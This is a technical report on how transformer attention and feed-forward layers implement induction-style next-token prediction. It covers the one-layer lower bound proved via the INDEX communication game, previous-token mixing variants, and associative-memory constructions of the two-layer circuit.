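# How attention and feed-forward layers together implement induction-style next-token prediction

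## Transformers, next-token prediction and the induction task

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols by alternating attention layers and feed-forward layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as the standard architecture for building large language models. The models this report covers work from left to right, using the text so far to assign a probability to every symbol that could come next.

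A good prediction depends partly on general knowledge of the language, which training stores in the model's weights, and partly on the text itself. Suppose a story introduces a character with the surname Dursley, and the model's vocabulary breaks that name into pieces. The first time the name appears, little in ordinary English makes the second piece likely after the first. When the first piece appears again a page later, the second is the obvious guess because it followed the first before. In induction-style prediction, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and predicts whatever followed it there. Researchers know a good deal about how transformers do this. What attention and feed-forward layers each contribute is less settled, partly because much of the theory describes attention alone, while the language models in everyday use have both.

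### The parts of a transformer

The input to a language model is a string of tokens, entries in a fixed vocabulary that holds common words, fragments of rarer ones and punctuation marks. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked with a vocabulary of about 50,000. An embedding table turns each token $t_i$ into a vector of $d$ numbers. Nothing in that vector tells where in the sequence the token stands, so many models add a second vector $p_i$ for position $i$:

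$$x_i = E(t_i) + p_i$$

Other models leave the token vectors alone and build the distance between two positions directly into the attention scores.

The vector $x_i$ is the starting value of the residual stream at position $i$. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so after several layers the vector at a position is the sum of the original embedding and all the layers' outputs there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, treat this sum as central, because it lets a researcher split a model's computation into separate contributions. The stream also has room for more than one thing at a time. It runs to hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and different layers can write to different subspaces of it. One position can therefore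 hold its own token and, alongside, a record of the token before it. (Most models rescale the stream before each layer, a step called layer normalisation that the theory usually leaves out.)

An attention layer consists of several heads that operate in parallel. Each head uses three weight matrices to compute a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at all positions up to $i$ and turns the comparisons into weights:

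$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad j \le i$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Exponentiating the scores and dividing by their total is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The restriction $j \le i$ is the causal mask; without it, the model could during training simply copy the token it has to predict. The head finally takes the weighted average of the values, passes it through a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

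$$W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that these formulas describe two separable jobs. The query and key matrices determine which positions a head takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information it takes and the form in which it writes it.

A feed-forward layer is simpler. At each position it computes

$$F(x_i) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x_i + b_1) + b_2$$

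and adds the result to the stream, where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. After the last layer, a readout matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, the logits, and a softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token.

Only the attention formula contains a sum over positions, so attention moves information between positions, while a feed-forward layer acts on one position at a time. Without attention layers, the prediction after a token depends only on that token and its position, however many feed-forward layers remain, and what followed an earlier occurrence of the same token cannot affect it. Elhage and colleagues observe that a model with no layers at all can at best reproduce the pair statistics of its training data, such as the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Current models use variants of these layers, such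 as the grouped queries and gated feed-forward units of Llama 3 or the mixture of expert networks in DeepSeek-V3, but attention is still the only one of the two that moves information between positions.

It is less clear from the formulas which layers do the rest of the work. With its weights $a_{ij}$ held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the residual stream. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) points out that a linear map sends the sum of two embeddings to the sum of their separate results, so it cannot give the pair an output of its own. A feed-forward layer can do this. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) collects explicit weight settings with which feed-forward layers exactly compute any Boolean function, take a maximum, or choose between two values on a condition. Attention is also nonlinear when its weights can vary.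 Its scores are products of queries and keys, which are a natural way to compare two tokens, so either kind of layer could in principle help find a match. Parameter counts give no reason to dismiss the feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters by Elhage and colleagues' estimate.

### The induction task

The induction task is usually written [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Token A occurs, followed by B, and when A occurs again later in the text, the correct prediction is B. The rule holds for any tokens A and B, which distinguishes it from a table of memorised pairs such as "Barack Obama".

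Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, found heads that do this while analyzing small transformers without feed-forward layers, and named them induction heads. In two-layer models, induction heads in the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, and raised the probability of those tokens. These heads relied on a head in the first layer that copies each token's identity one position forward. They also worked on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help.

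The same group wanted to look for such heads in models of many sizes, including models with feed-forward layers whose weights are much harder to read. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour. The test input is a random sequence that repeats. When a token A recurs in the repeated part, the head has to raise the probability of B, the token that followed A the first time. The sequence is random because on ordinary text a head could score well merely by copying tokens that are plausible neighbours. The name is an analogy with inductive reasoning, from "B followed A" to "B will follow A again". Olsson and colleagues also proposed a looser version in which A and B need only resemble their earlier counterparts, as when a head matches words with their translations. They had examples of this looser behaviour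 but no general proof of the mechanism.

The task is still ambiguous when A has occurred several times with different successors. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, use the latest match. For position $i$, let $j$ be the largest index below $i$ with $t_j = t_i$; the correct output is $t_{j+1}$, or a special symbol if no such $j$ exists. This gives every position exactly one correct output, which is convenient for proofs. The alternative is to average over all earlier matches. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, call heads that do this statistical induction heads. After A B A B A C A, copying from the latest match gives C, while averaging gives B a probability of two thirds.

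### Markov chains and counting in context

Averaging makes sense when the successors of A are random. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next token's probabilities depend only on the current token, or on the last $k$ tokens for a chain of order $k$. With three possible tokens, an order-1 chain can be written as a table with three rows, where row A lists the probabilities that A, B or C comes after A. Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on sequences that each came from a new chain with a randomly drawn table. Memorising any one table doesn't help with this task, so the model has to estimate the current table from the sequence so far.

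The natural estimate is a count. Write $c_{ab}$ for the number of times $b$ has followed $a$ in the sequence. The in-context count estimate is

$$\hat{P}(b \mid a) = \frac{c_{ab}}{\sum_{b'} c_{ab'}}$$

In the sequence A B A C A B A, the last token is A. The earlier As, at positions 1, 3 and 5, were followed by B, C and B, so the estimated probabilities for the next token are 2/3 for B, 1/3 for C and 0 for A. A predictor that ignored order and counted single tokens would give A the highest probability, because A makes up four of the seven tokens, even though A has never followed A. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, call the single-token frequencies one-point statistics and the pair frequencies two-point statistics.

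A probability of zero after three observations is overconfident. In Edelman and colleagues' main experiments every possible row of the table is equally likely at the outset, and Bayes' rule then says to add one to each count:

$$\hat{P}(b \mid a) = \frac{c_{ab} + 1}{N_a + V}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of transitions out of $a$ so far and $V$ the number of distinct tokens. For the example this gives 1/2 for B, 1/3 for C and 1/6 for A. The correction fades as the sequence grows.

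Data becomes scarce again with longer contexts. Under order-2 matching, the last two tokens of A B A C A B A are B A, which occurred once before and was followed by C. The prediction therefore changes from mostly B to certainly C on the basis of a single match. An order-$k$ chain over $V$ tokens has $V^k$ contexts to distinguish, and D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that for large $k$ exact matches are too rare to support reliable prediction.

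Attention suits the count estimate because softmax weights already form an average. Suppose that at the final A some head gives a score of 5 to positions 2, 4 and 6, which hold the successors of the earlier As, and a score of 0 to the other four positions. Each of the three successors then receives a weight of about 0.33, the other positions share less than one per cent, and the head's average is very nearly two parts B to one part C. The larger the gap in scores, the closer the average comes to the exact count. (Producing such scores is the job of the two-head circuit.)

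The readout applies a softmax to the logits, so if the logits are the estimated probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the model outputs roughly 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. The model outputs the estimate itself only if the logits are the logarithms of those probabilities, up to a constant, and the logarithm is not a linear function. Edelman and colleagues' hand-built version avoids this problem by treating the output vector as the probabilities. A model with a standard readout has to approximate the logarithm, and a feed-forward layer could plausibly do this because the conversion involves only one position.

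### What each kind of evidence can show

A lower bound is a proof that no model of a given kind and size can do the task. Sanford and colleagues prove that for a transformer with a single attention layer to do it, the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. The proof covers every possible setting of the weights, which no experiment could do. It does not rule out a very large one-layer model, or a small one that errs on some inputs, and it does not show whether training would find a solution in a deeper model.

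In a construction, someone writes down weights and proves that they do the task, which shows that a given set of parts is enough. Edelman and colleagues construct two attention layers that compute the count estimate, so feed-forward layers are not needed for it in principle. This doesn't show whether a trained model that has feed-forward layers uses them. Yang and colleagues ask their readers to note any dependence of a construction's parameters on input length, since unlimited dependence can make the construction unrealistically powerful. Edelman and colleagues' weights give the exact count only in the limit as one of them goes to infinity. D'Angelo and colleagues show that with finite weights, the same sort of circuit also gives some credit to partial matches and so computes a smoothed estimate. They found this smoothing in trained transformers.

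Researchers can train a small transformer on artificial data to see what it learns, because they can calculate the best possible prediction and the network is small enough to inspect. What it learns depends on the data as much as on the architecture. Gibson and colleagues trained two-layer transformers, with attention and a feed-forward layer in each layer, on sequences from a fixed set of ten-state Markov chains. The network formed an induction circuit when the set was large enough, but with a small set it memorised the chains and used the context to identify which one had generated the sequence. To trace the circuits, they replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. The induction circuit ran mainly through the first feed-forward layer. An induction head does not need a feed-forward layer, so constructing one by hand could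 not have revealed this.

An analysis of gradients shows mathematically how training changes the weights, so it can explain why a circuit forms and in what order its parts appear. However, it requires a simplified model. Bietti and colleagues froze the embeddings and several attention matrices at random values, and reduced the feed-forward part to a single matrix, which makes it linear. Their account of how attention learns may well carry over to full transformers, but it cannot show what the nonlinearity of a real feed-forward layer contributes.

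Language models trained on text are too large for a complete analysis of this kind, so researchers ablate a component, which means removing or replacing its output, and measure how much the model's behaviour degrades. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when activations from a corrupted input replace all those outside the circuit. In practice a circuit is rarely necessary, sufficient and sparse at once, and they estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

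Ablation results are easy to over-interpret. Several induction heads often operate in parallel, and according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), weaker heads can replace the strongest one with almost no loss of accuracy, so a small effect does not prove that a head was doing nothing. Large effects are also ambiguous. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports ablations in eight small open language models. In one of them, Pythia-70M, zeroing the strongest induction head changed a score for copying from context by 1.41, and zeroing the feed-forward layer at the same depth changed it by 2.16. That feed-forward layer may carry out part of the induction, or it may supply something that later layers need for any task. The two numbers fit both explanations, so the paper claims only that induction circuits play a causal part, not that attention matters more than the feed-forward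 layer.

Olsson and colleagues' broadest claim was that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as the context gets longer. They rated their evidence for this claim as strong and causal in small attention-only models, medium and causal in small models with feed-forward layers, and medium and correlational in large models.

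## Why a single attention layer cannot do the task efficiently

A model with one attention layer computes all its keys and values before any information has moved between positions. The key at position $j$ is a function of the token $t_j$ and the number $j$, so the score that the last position $n$ gives to position $j$ depends only on $t_n$, $n$, $t_j$ and $j$. Induction needs a score that depends on $t_{j-1}$, but the key at B's position contains no information about the A that came before it.

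The correct prediction after A B C D A is B, and after C B A D A it is D. Positions 2 and 4 hold the same tokens in both sequences, so they have the same keys and values, and the final A gives them the same scores before normalisation. The final A can attend to the earlier A, but the value there contains only A and its position. A second head in the same layer cannot use that position to fetch the next token, because all heads in a layer receive the same input.

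A one-layer model computes the value at the first A from that position's embedding alone, with or without a causal mask. The mask is therefore not the cause of the difficulty, although Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, attributes it to the mask because it stops the first A from attending to the B after it. One layer can also fetch a token from far back when the query contains the token's position, so distance is not the difficulty. Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, study this in index lookup, where the sequence ends with a number and the model has to output the token at that position. They prove that one layer can do this with a width proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length, and their trained one-layer models of width 64 were nearly perfect at lengths up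 to 400. The induction task differs because the query contains only A, and the position of the token to fetch depends on where the earlier A is.

### The theorem and its proof

In symbols, the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues for a one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, embedding dimension $m$ and $p$ bits of precision is

$$hmp = \Omega(n)$$

where $n$ is the sequence length and $\Omega(n)$ means at least some fixed constant times $n$. Three symbols in the alphabet are enough for this. With two layers, one head per layer, a constant dimension and a precision proportional to $\log n$ suffice, as long as the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols. Doubling the sequence length therefore doubles the size that the bound demands of a one-layer model, while the two-layer model needs only a few more bits of precision.

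Sanford and colleagues call this gap exponential because $n$ is exponential in $\log n$. Their theorem is about ordinary softmax attention, and the required size grows linearly with the sequence length. The word "exponential" has caused some confusion, and *Momentum Attention* (2026) wrongly describes the theorem as showing that a single-layer model with hard attention needs a width exponential in the sequence length.

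The proof uses the transformer to play a communication game called INDEX. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$, and Bob has a number $i^*$ between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing $i^*$, and Bob must then name the bit $f_{i^*}$. Her message needs at least $k$ bits. With fewer, there would be fewer possible messages than strings, so two different strings would produce the same message. If $i^*$ is a position where those strings differ, Bob gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one.

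Now suppose that a one-layer transformer solves the induction task over the symbols 0, 1 and ?. Alice and Bob write down a sequence of length $n = 2k+1$ together:

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

Alice's bits fill the even positions and Bob fills the odd ones. He writes ? just before the bit he wants and again at the end of the sequence, and 0 everywhere else. If Alice has 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is 0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?. The last symbol has occurred once before, at position 5, and the symbol after it was 1. The correct induction output is always the bit Bob wants.

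Neither player has the whole sequence, so neither can simply run the transformer. Both know that the last symbol is ?, however, and so both know every head's query at that position. Write $s(\cdot)$ for the score that this query gives to a symbol and $v(\cdot)$ for the symbol's value, leaving out the dependence on position. Alice can compute her share of a head's output by herself:

$$N_A = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s(f_i)}\, v(f_i), \qquad Z_A = \sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{s(f_i)}$$

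Bob can compute the same two sums, $N_B$ and $Z_B$, over his markers and the final ?. The head's output is

$$Y = \frac{N_A + N_B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

so Bob needs nothing from Alice except $N_A$ and $Z_A$. These sums of exponentials may be enormous. Alice therefore sends the average $N_A/Z_A$, which has $m$ coordinates, none larger than the largest value, together with the single number $\log Z_A$. Sanford and colleagues show that if she rounds these to $3p$ bits of precision, Bob recovers $Y$ to within $2^{-p}$, which is accurate enough to leave the model's answer unchanged.

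Alice does this for every head, so her message has at most $Chmp$ bits for some constant $C$. Bob adds up the head outputs, applies whatever the model does after attention, and reads off $f_{i^*}$. He has won the game, so the message must have had at least $k$ bits:

$$hmp \ge \frac{k}{C} = \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The proof relies on splitting attention's sums into Alice's part and Bob's part. This is possible because each position contributes one term to the numerator and one to the denominator, and each term depends on a single token besides the query. Adding a first attention layer that copies tokens one position forward prevents this split. The vector at each even position then contains Bob's marker as well as Alice's bit, so Alice can no longer compute her terms. Bhattamishra and colleagues show that no argument of this type can work against two layers.

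### What a feed-forward layer after attention can add

The argument still holds when feed-forward layers follow attention, because Bob's last step can apply any function to the attention output. In Sanford and colleagues' model, this function takes the position and the vector there, so it can represent any number of feed-forward layers of any width. The queries, keys and values can also be arbitrary functions of a token and its position, so adding a feed-forward layer before attention does not avoid the limit either. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove a similar result for a layer that explicitly ends in a feed-forward network. Alice and Bob can compute its output by exchanging $3m(p + \log n)h$ bits, however the positions are divided between them. The width of the feed-forward network does not appear in the formula because the network receives only the attention output at its position.

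A feed-forward layer can take over the search if attention delivers nearly the whole sequence. If the three symbols are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and one head attends equally to all positions with the value $t_j/3^j$ at position $j$, then the head's output is, up to a factor of $1/n$, a number whose base-3 digits spell out the entire sequence. The head only collects the tokens, and a sufficiently powerful nonlinear function can then read the digits, find the earlier match and return the next symbol. The head needs precision proportional to $n$ to do this, which matches the theorem's lower bound, so the bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

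Allen-Zhu describes the same strategy using width instead of precision. A one-layer transformer can gather most of the context into one position and leave the lookup to the feed-forward layer. In a copying experiment with 500 tokens, a one-layer model needed a hidden size of at least 128, while a two-layer model succeeded with 16. The extra width is consistent with this strategy, but the experiment compares only sizes and accuracies, so it does not establish how the wide model found its answers.

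A single attention layer followed by a powerful enough feed-forward layer can easily compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A head that attends equally to all $n$ positions can output the fraction of ones, which needs only about $\log n$ bits, and an unrestricted function can then tell whether the count is odd. With a weaker function, the layer needs more heads. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) proves that if a rational function of degree at most $r$ follows an attention layer with $h$ heads, computing parity requires $hr \ge n/4$. Induction allows no such tradeoff between heads and the power of the function, because any of Alice's $k$ bits may turn out to be the answer, so no short summary of the sequence is enough.

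In *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026) remove the feed-forward layer and allow unlimited width and precision. They prove that $2^n$ heads can then compute any function of $n$ bits. The hard sequences in the INDEX proof have only two possible symbols at each position, so a large enough attention-only layer can solve the induction task on them too. Their lower bound is for a harder task, $k$-hop induction, in which the model repeats the lookup $k$ times. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example b a e b c a b e b d e a. The last a previously occurred before b, so the one-hop answer is b. That b previously occurred before c, so the two-hop answer is c. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that $k$ heads in one attention-only layer cannot do $(k+1)$-hop induction at any width or precision.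 For the ordinary one-hop task, this shows only that the layer needs at least one head, so the case against a single layer still depends on the bit-counting argument.

### Where the bound applies

The theorem concerns worst-case inputs, so a small one-layer model can still succeed on easy data. For example, if all the training sequences have the form A B A, a head that copies the previous token always predicts B correctly. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* that such a head fails on the sequence A B C A.

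The bound is also weak for sequences of ordinary length. With the rounding in the proof, each number in Alice's message takes about $4p$ bits. For a single head of width 64 with 32-bit precision, the message is about 8,200 bits, so the proof reaches a contradiction only for sequences of more than about 16,000 tokens. Bhattamishra and colleagues acknowledge that, at double precision, their lower bounds apply only to very long sequences.

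Trained one-layer models struggle with far fewer tokens than the INDEX argument needs to rule them out. Xu and colleagues trained models with about 20 million non-embedding parameters and a hidden size of 1,024 on random sequences over 8,000 tokens, in which every repeated token had the same successor as before. The two-layer model learned the task perfectly, but the standard one-layer model struggled. At that width, even with 16-bit precision, the INDEX argument doesn't rule out a one-layer solution below about 130,000 tokens. Bietti and colleagues also had difficulty training one-layer models on their version of the task.

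The discrepancy is easy to measure in Bhattamishra and colleagues' experiments on nested brackets, another task for which the size of a one-layer model must grow linearly with the input length. A one-layer model of width 256 was nearly perfect up to length 100 but struggled beyond it, while a two-layer model of width 64 managed length 400. The theorem cannot explain the one-layer model's failures, because at length 400 with 32-bit precision it requires a width of only about 4 from a single head. The theorem allows arbitrary functions and the best possible weights, whereas a real transformer has linear queries and keys, a feed-forward layer of limited size, and weights that gradient descent has to find. Either the restricted functions or the difficulty of finding good weights could account for the difference.

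### Layers that mix in the previous token

If the difficulty is that B's key contains nothing about A, a small change to the keys should remove it. Olsson and colleagues tested this with what they call smeared keys. Each head has a trainable number $\alpha$, and a sigmoid function turns it into a mixing weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The head then replaces its keys by

$$\tilde{k}_j = \lambda k_j + (1-\lambda) k_{j-1}$$

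and leaves the values alone. With $\lambda$ close to 0, the key at B's position is the key of A, while the value there is still B. A single head can then match A and copy B.

In their ordinary language models with two or more layers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. The gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. One-layer models showed much of this improvement only with smeared keys, which also made deeper models improve earlier. This is good evidence that the missing previous token held the one-layer models back, though Olsson and colleagues warn against strong conclusions about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute.

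Smeared keys do not refute the theorem, which assumes that each key depends on one token and its position. In the INDEX game, Alice's term for position $2i$ would become

$$e^{\lambda s(f_i)}\, e^{(1-\lambda) s(e_i)}\, v(f_i)$$

and the middle factor contains Bob's marker. Alice cannot add up such terms without knowing where his ? stands, so the short message no longer exists.

Xu and colleagues' KV shifting attention falls outside the theorem's assumptions in the same way. It mixes each key with the previous key and each value with the previous value, using four trainable numbers per head. They prove that one such head can represent an induction head exactly, with half the width that a known two-layer construction uses to approximate one. In the 8,000-token experiment, their one-layer model learned the task perfectly and faster than the standard two-layer model.

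Allen-Zhu's Canon layers do the mixing outside the attention formula. A Canon layer adds to each position's vector a weighted sum of that vector and the vectors at the three previous positions. With these layers, a one-layer transformer did the 500-token copying task at hidden size 16, as the two-layer model had. Canon layers also help much deeper models, but that is not evidence about induction in particular. A later part of the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), attributes most of the gain to later layers, where mixing neighbours helps a model learn multi-step tasks. Its large training runs also changed the position encoding, so they do not isolate the effect of Canon layers in transformers.

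More recently, Maitra, Sood and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Phase Space Attention* to add to each query and key a multiple $\gamma$ of its change since the previous position. They state that this falls outside the premise of Sanford and colleagues' argument and does not contradict the bound. Their control experiments support the explanation in terms of keys. Changing only the keys gave an accuracy of 0.949, compared with 0.811 for changing both keys and queries, while changing only the queries gave results below chance. They conclude that the key-only version is the better choice for one-layer induction. On a version of the task with random offsets, however, the best setting was $\gamma = 0$, which is ordinary attention.

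One result looks like a direct counterexample from its title alone. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025), in *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, study a task in which a trigger token has to recall the token that followed it earlier, and prove that one layer can make the best possible predictions. The input to their layer at position $j$ is

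$$x_j = E(t_j) + \tilde{E}(t_{j-1})$$

where $\tilde{E}$ is a second embedding table for the previous token. The first half of the induction circuit is therefore already in the input, and the single layer only has to do the second half. Their proof is correct for that model, but a transformer that starts from ordinary token and position embeddings has to build the second term itself.

### One layer used several times

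Another way to keep a single set of weights is to apply the same layer repeatedly. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, trained such looped models on 16-hop induction, with sequences of 256 letters from an alphabet of four. A one-layer model was right 48.9 per cent of the time, where guessing gives at least 25 per cent. The same layer applied six times reached 99.9 per cent, which matched the accuracy of an ordinary six-layer model with six times the parameters. With 32 hops, one pass reached 49.0 per cent and six passes reached 99.5 per cent.

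The looped model has one layer's worth of parameters, but its second pass computes keys from vectors that the first pass has already changed, so B's position can contain a record of A. Saunshi and colleagues therefore treat looping as depth with shared weights. These results are consistent with the theorem, which covers a single pass of attention. The same holds for two heads inside what a designer calls one layer, if the second head reads the first head's output. Induction needs two attention steps in sequence, or some other way of bringing the previous token into the key, but the two steps can share weights.

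## Building the circuit from two attention layers

The smallest induction circuit has one attention head in each of two layers. In layer 1, a previous-token head attends from every position $i$ to position $i-1$ and adds the identity of the token there to the residual stream at $i$, in a subspace separate from the one that holds $i$'s own token. In layer 2, an induction head compares the current token with what that subspace holds at every position. Where the two match, the head copies the token at the matching position to the output.

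For the sequence A B A C A B A, the stream after layer 1 contains the following tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own token | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Previous token | – | A | B | A | C | A | B |

The current token is the A at position 7. Positions 2, 4 and 6 have A as their previous token, so the induction head attends to them and copies B, C and B. The causal mask lets position 1 attend only to itself, so the previous-token head would record the first A as its own predecessor and create a false match. Elhage and colleagues put a special start token in front of their texts, which also avoids this problem.

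A later head can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call the second case "key composition", and it is the only kind the circuit needs, since the query and the value both come from the tokens' original embeddings. Composition through the values would not be enough, because it moves information that an earlier head has already moved but doesn't affect where the later head attends. When Elhage and colleagues removed all such value paths from a two-layer attention-only model, its loss changed little.

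A second algorithm works in models that keep position vectors in the residual stream. A layer-1 head can attend from the final A to an earlier A and copy that position's vector. A layer-2 head can then turn the copy into a query for the position right after the earlier A. This algorithm composes the heads through the queries and, like the first, it uses only attention.

### Weight matrices as associative memories

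Bietti and colleagues write the weights of the key-composition circuit as associative memories, matrices that store pairs of vectors. The building block is the outer product $v u^\top$. If $u$ has length one, this matrix turns $u$ into $v$, and it turns any vector orthogonal to $u$ into zero. A sum of outer products stores many pairs at once:

$$W = \sum_i v_i u_i^\top, \qquad W u_i = v_i \ \text{ if the } u_i \text{ are orthonormal}$$

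Because $W$ is linear, a memory that stores only position vectors gives the same result for the sum $E(B) + p_2$ as for $p_2$ alone.

Bietti and colleagues set the query matrices to the identity, so the score between a query vector $x$ and a key vector $y$ is $x^\top W_K\, y$. Three memories then make up the circuit:

$$W_K^{(1)} = \beta_1 \sum_{t=2}^{T} p_t\, p_{t-1}^\top$$

$$W_K^{(2)} = \beta_2 \sum_{a} E(a)\,\big(R\,E(a)\big)^\top$$

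$$W_O^{(2)} = \sum_{a} u_a \big(S\,E(a)\big)^\top$$

Here $T$ is the maximum length, $u_a$ is the readout vector for token $a$, and $R$ and $S$ are fixed random matrices. $R$ is the product of the first head's output and value matrices, and $S$ is the second head's value matrix. The multipliers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ equal one in the original formulas, but Bietti and colleagues note that larger values make attention more peaked.

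The random matrix $R$ provides the separate subspace by mapping $E(A)$ to a vector of about the same length that is nearly orthogonal to every embedding, including $E(A)$. A position with $E(A)$ in its stream has A as its own token, and a position with $R\,E(A)$ in its stream has A as its previous token.

Suppose the text is A B … A. At position 2, the first memory gives position 1 a score of $\beta_1$ and position 2 a score of zero. If $\beta_1$ is large, the head attends to position 1 and adds $R\,E(A)$ to the stream at position 2. It also adds $R\,p_1$, which the later memories map to roughly zero. At the final A, the query contains $E(A)$. The second memory matches this with the $R\,E(A)$ at position 2 and gives that position a score of $\beta_2$. The value at position 2 contains $S\,E(B)$. The third memory maps this to $u_B$, which raises the logit of B.

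The second sum can include just a subset of the tokens, in which case the head matches only those. The construction also has a feed-forward matrix, but it stores only the memorised pairs of the training language and is not used for matching.

The multipliers matter more than the formulas suggest. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, analyse the circuit with both multipliers equal to one. At position $t$ the previous token then has a score of 1 and the other $t-1$ available positions have a score of 0, so the previous token receives a weight of

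$$\frac{e}{e + t - 1}$$

The previous token gets 73 per cent of the weight at position 2, 35 per cent at position 6 and less than 3 per cent at position 100. This blurring also distorts the prediction. If A has been followed by two different tokens, one at position 4 and one at position 50, the formulas give the earlier one about 1.5 times as much attention as the later one, although each followed A once. With $\beta_1 = 10$, the previous token gets 99.6 per cent of the weight at position 100, but only 18 per cent at position 100,000. To keep that weight high, $\beta_1$ has to grow with the logarithm of the sequence length.

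Wang and Sato also replace the stored position pairs with a single vector $r_{-1}$, which marks the key one position back. The first memory becomes $\sum_a E(a)\, r_{-1}^\top$. This removes the built-in maximum length, but the previous token's weight still shrinks as $t$ grows unless a multiplier compensates.

### What limited dimension costs

Exactly orthogonal vectors need one dimension each. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the current token and the previous token would take up 100,000 dimensions between them, before any positions. Random vectors are much cheaper. In $d$ dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.09 for $d = 128$ and 0.03 for $d = 1{,}024$. Yang and colleagues give a width that is enough to keep all overlaps among $N$ random vectors below $\epsilon$, with a failure probability of at most $1/N^k$:

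$$m = \left\lceil \frac{12k}{\epsilon^2} \log(2N) \right\rceil$$

For 50,000 tokens, $\epsilon = 1/4$ and $k = 1$, this comes to 2,211 dimensions.

Small overlaps add up when one matrix stores many pairs. Bietti and colleagues assume that $d$ is large enough and do not calculate how many pairs fit, but a rough estimate is easy. When a memory of $N$ random pairs receives $u_i$, the correct output $v_i$ scores about 1, and a wrong output scores a random number of typical size

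$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{d} + \frac{N}{d^2}}$$

With 1,000 pairs in 128 dimensions, the typical wrong score is 0.28. The highest of a thousand wrong scores would be around 0.9, so mistakes would be common. In 1,024 dimensions, the typical wrong score falls to 0.05. Larger multipliers do not help, because they magnify right and wrong scores equally.

The matching step can avoid most of this noise. It only has to compare a token with a copy of the same token, so it doesn't need a stored list of pairs. Setting $W_K^{(2)} = \beta_2 R^\top$ gives a score of about $\beta_2$ when the tokens agree, and otherwise leaves a single small overlap, however large the vocabulary is. In real models, however, the comparison takes place in the head's own query and key space, which Elhage and colleagues put at 64 or 128 dimensions in typical cases. Among 50,000 random vectors in 64 dimensions, the one closest to A would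 overlap with it by about a half. A narrow head would therefore also give some weight to tokens that merely resemble A. (Trained embeddings are not random, so the actual figure could be better or worse.)

A feed-forward layer could reduce the noise. Bietti and colleagues suggest a nonlinear memory of the form

$$F(x) = \sum_i v_i\, \mathrm{ReLU}(u_i \cdot x - c)$$

in which any overlap smaller than the threshold $c$ contributes exactly zero. This may allow more pairs in the same width, at the price of one hidden unit per stored pair. Such a layer would tidy the signals that attention uses, and a wide enough model could do without it.

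### One head per layer is enough

Wang, E and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Get Rich*, prove that the circuit works with explicit error bounds. They define the induction head as a function of token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$ in $d$ dimensions:

$$\mathrm{IH}(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \sum_{s=2}^{L-1} a_s x_s, \qquad a_s = \frac{\exp(x_L^\top W^* x_{s-1})}{\sum_{r=2}^{L-1} \exp(x_L^\top W^* x_{r-1})}$$

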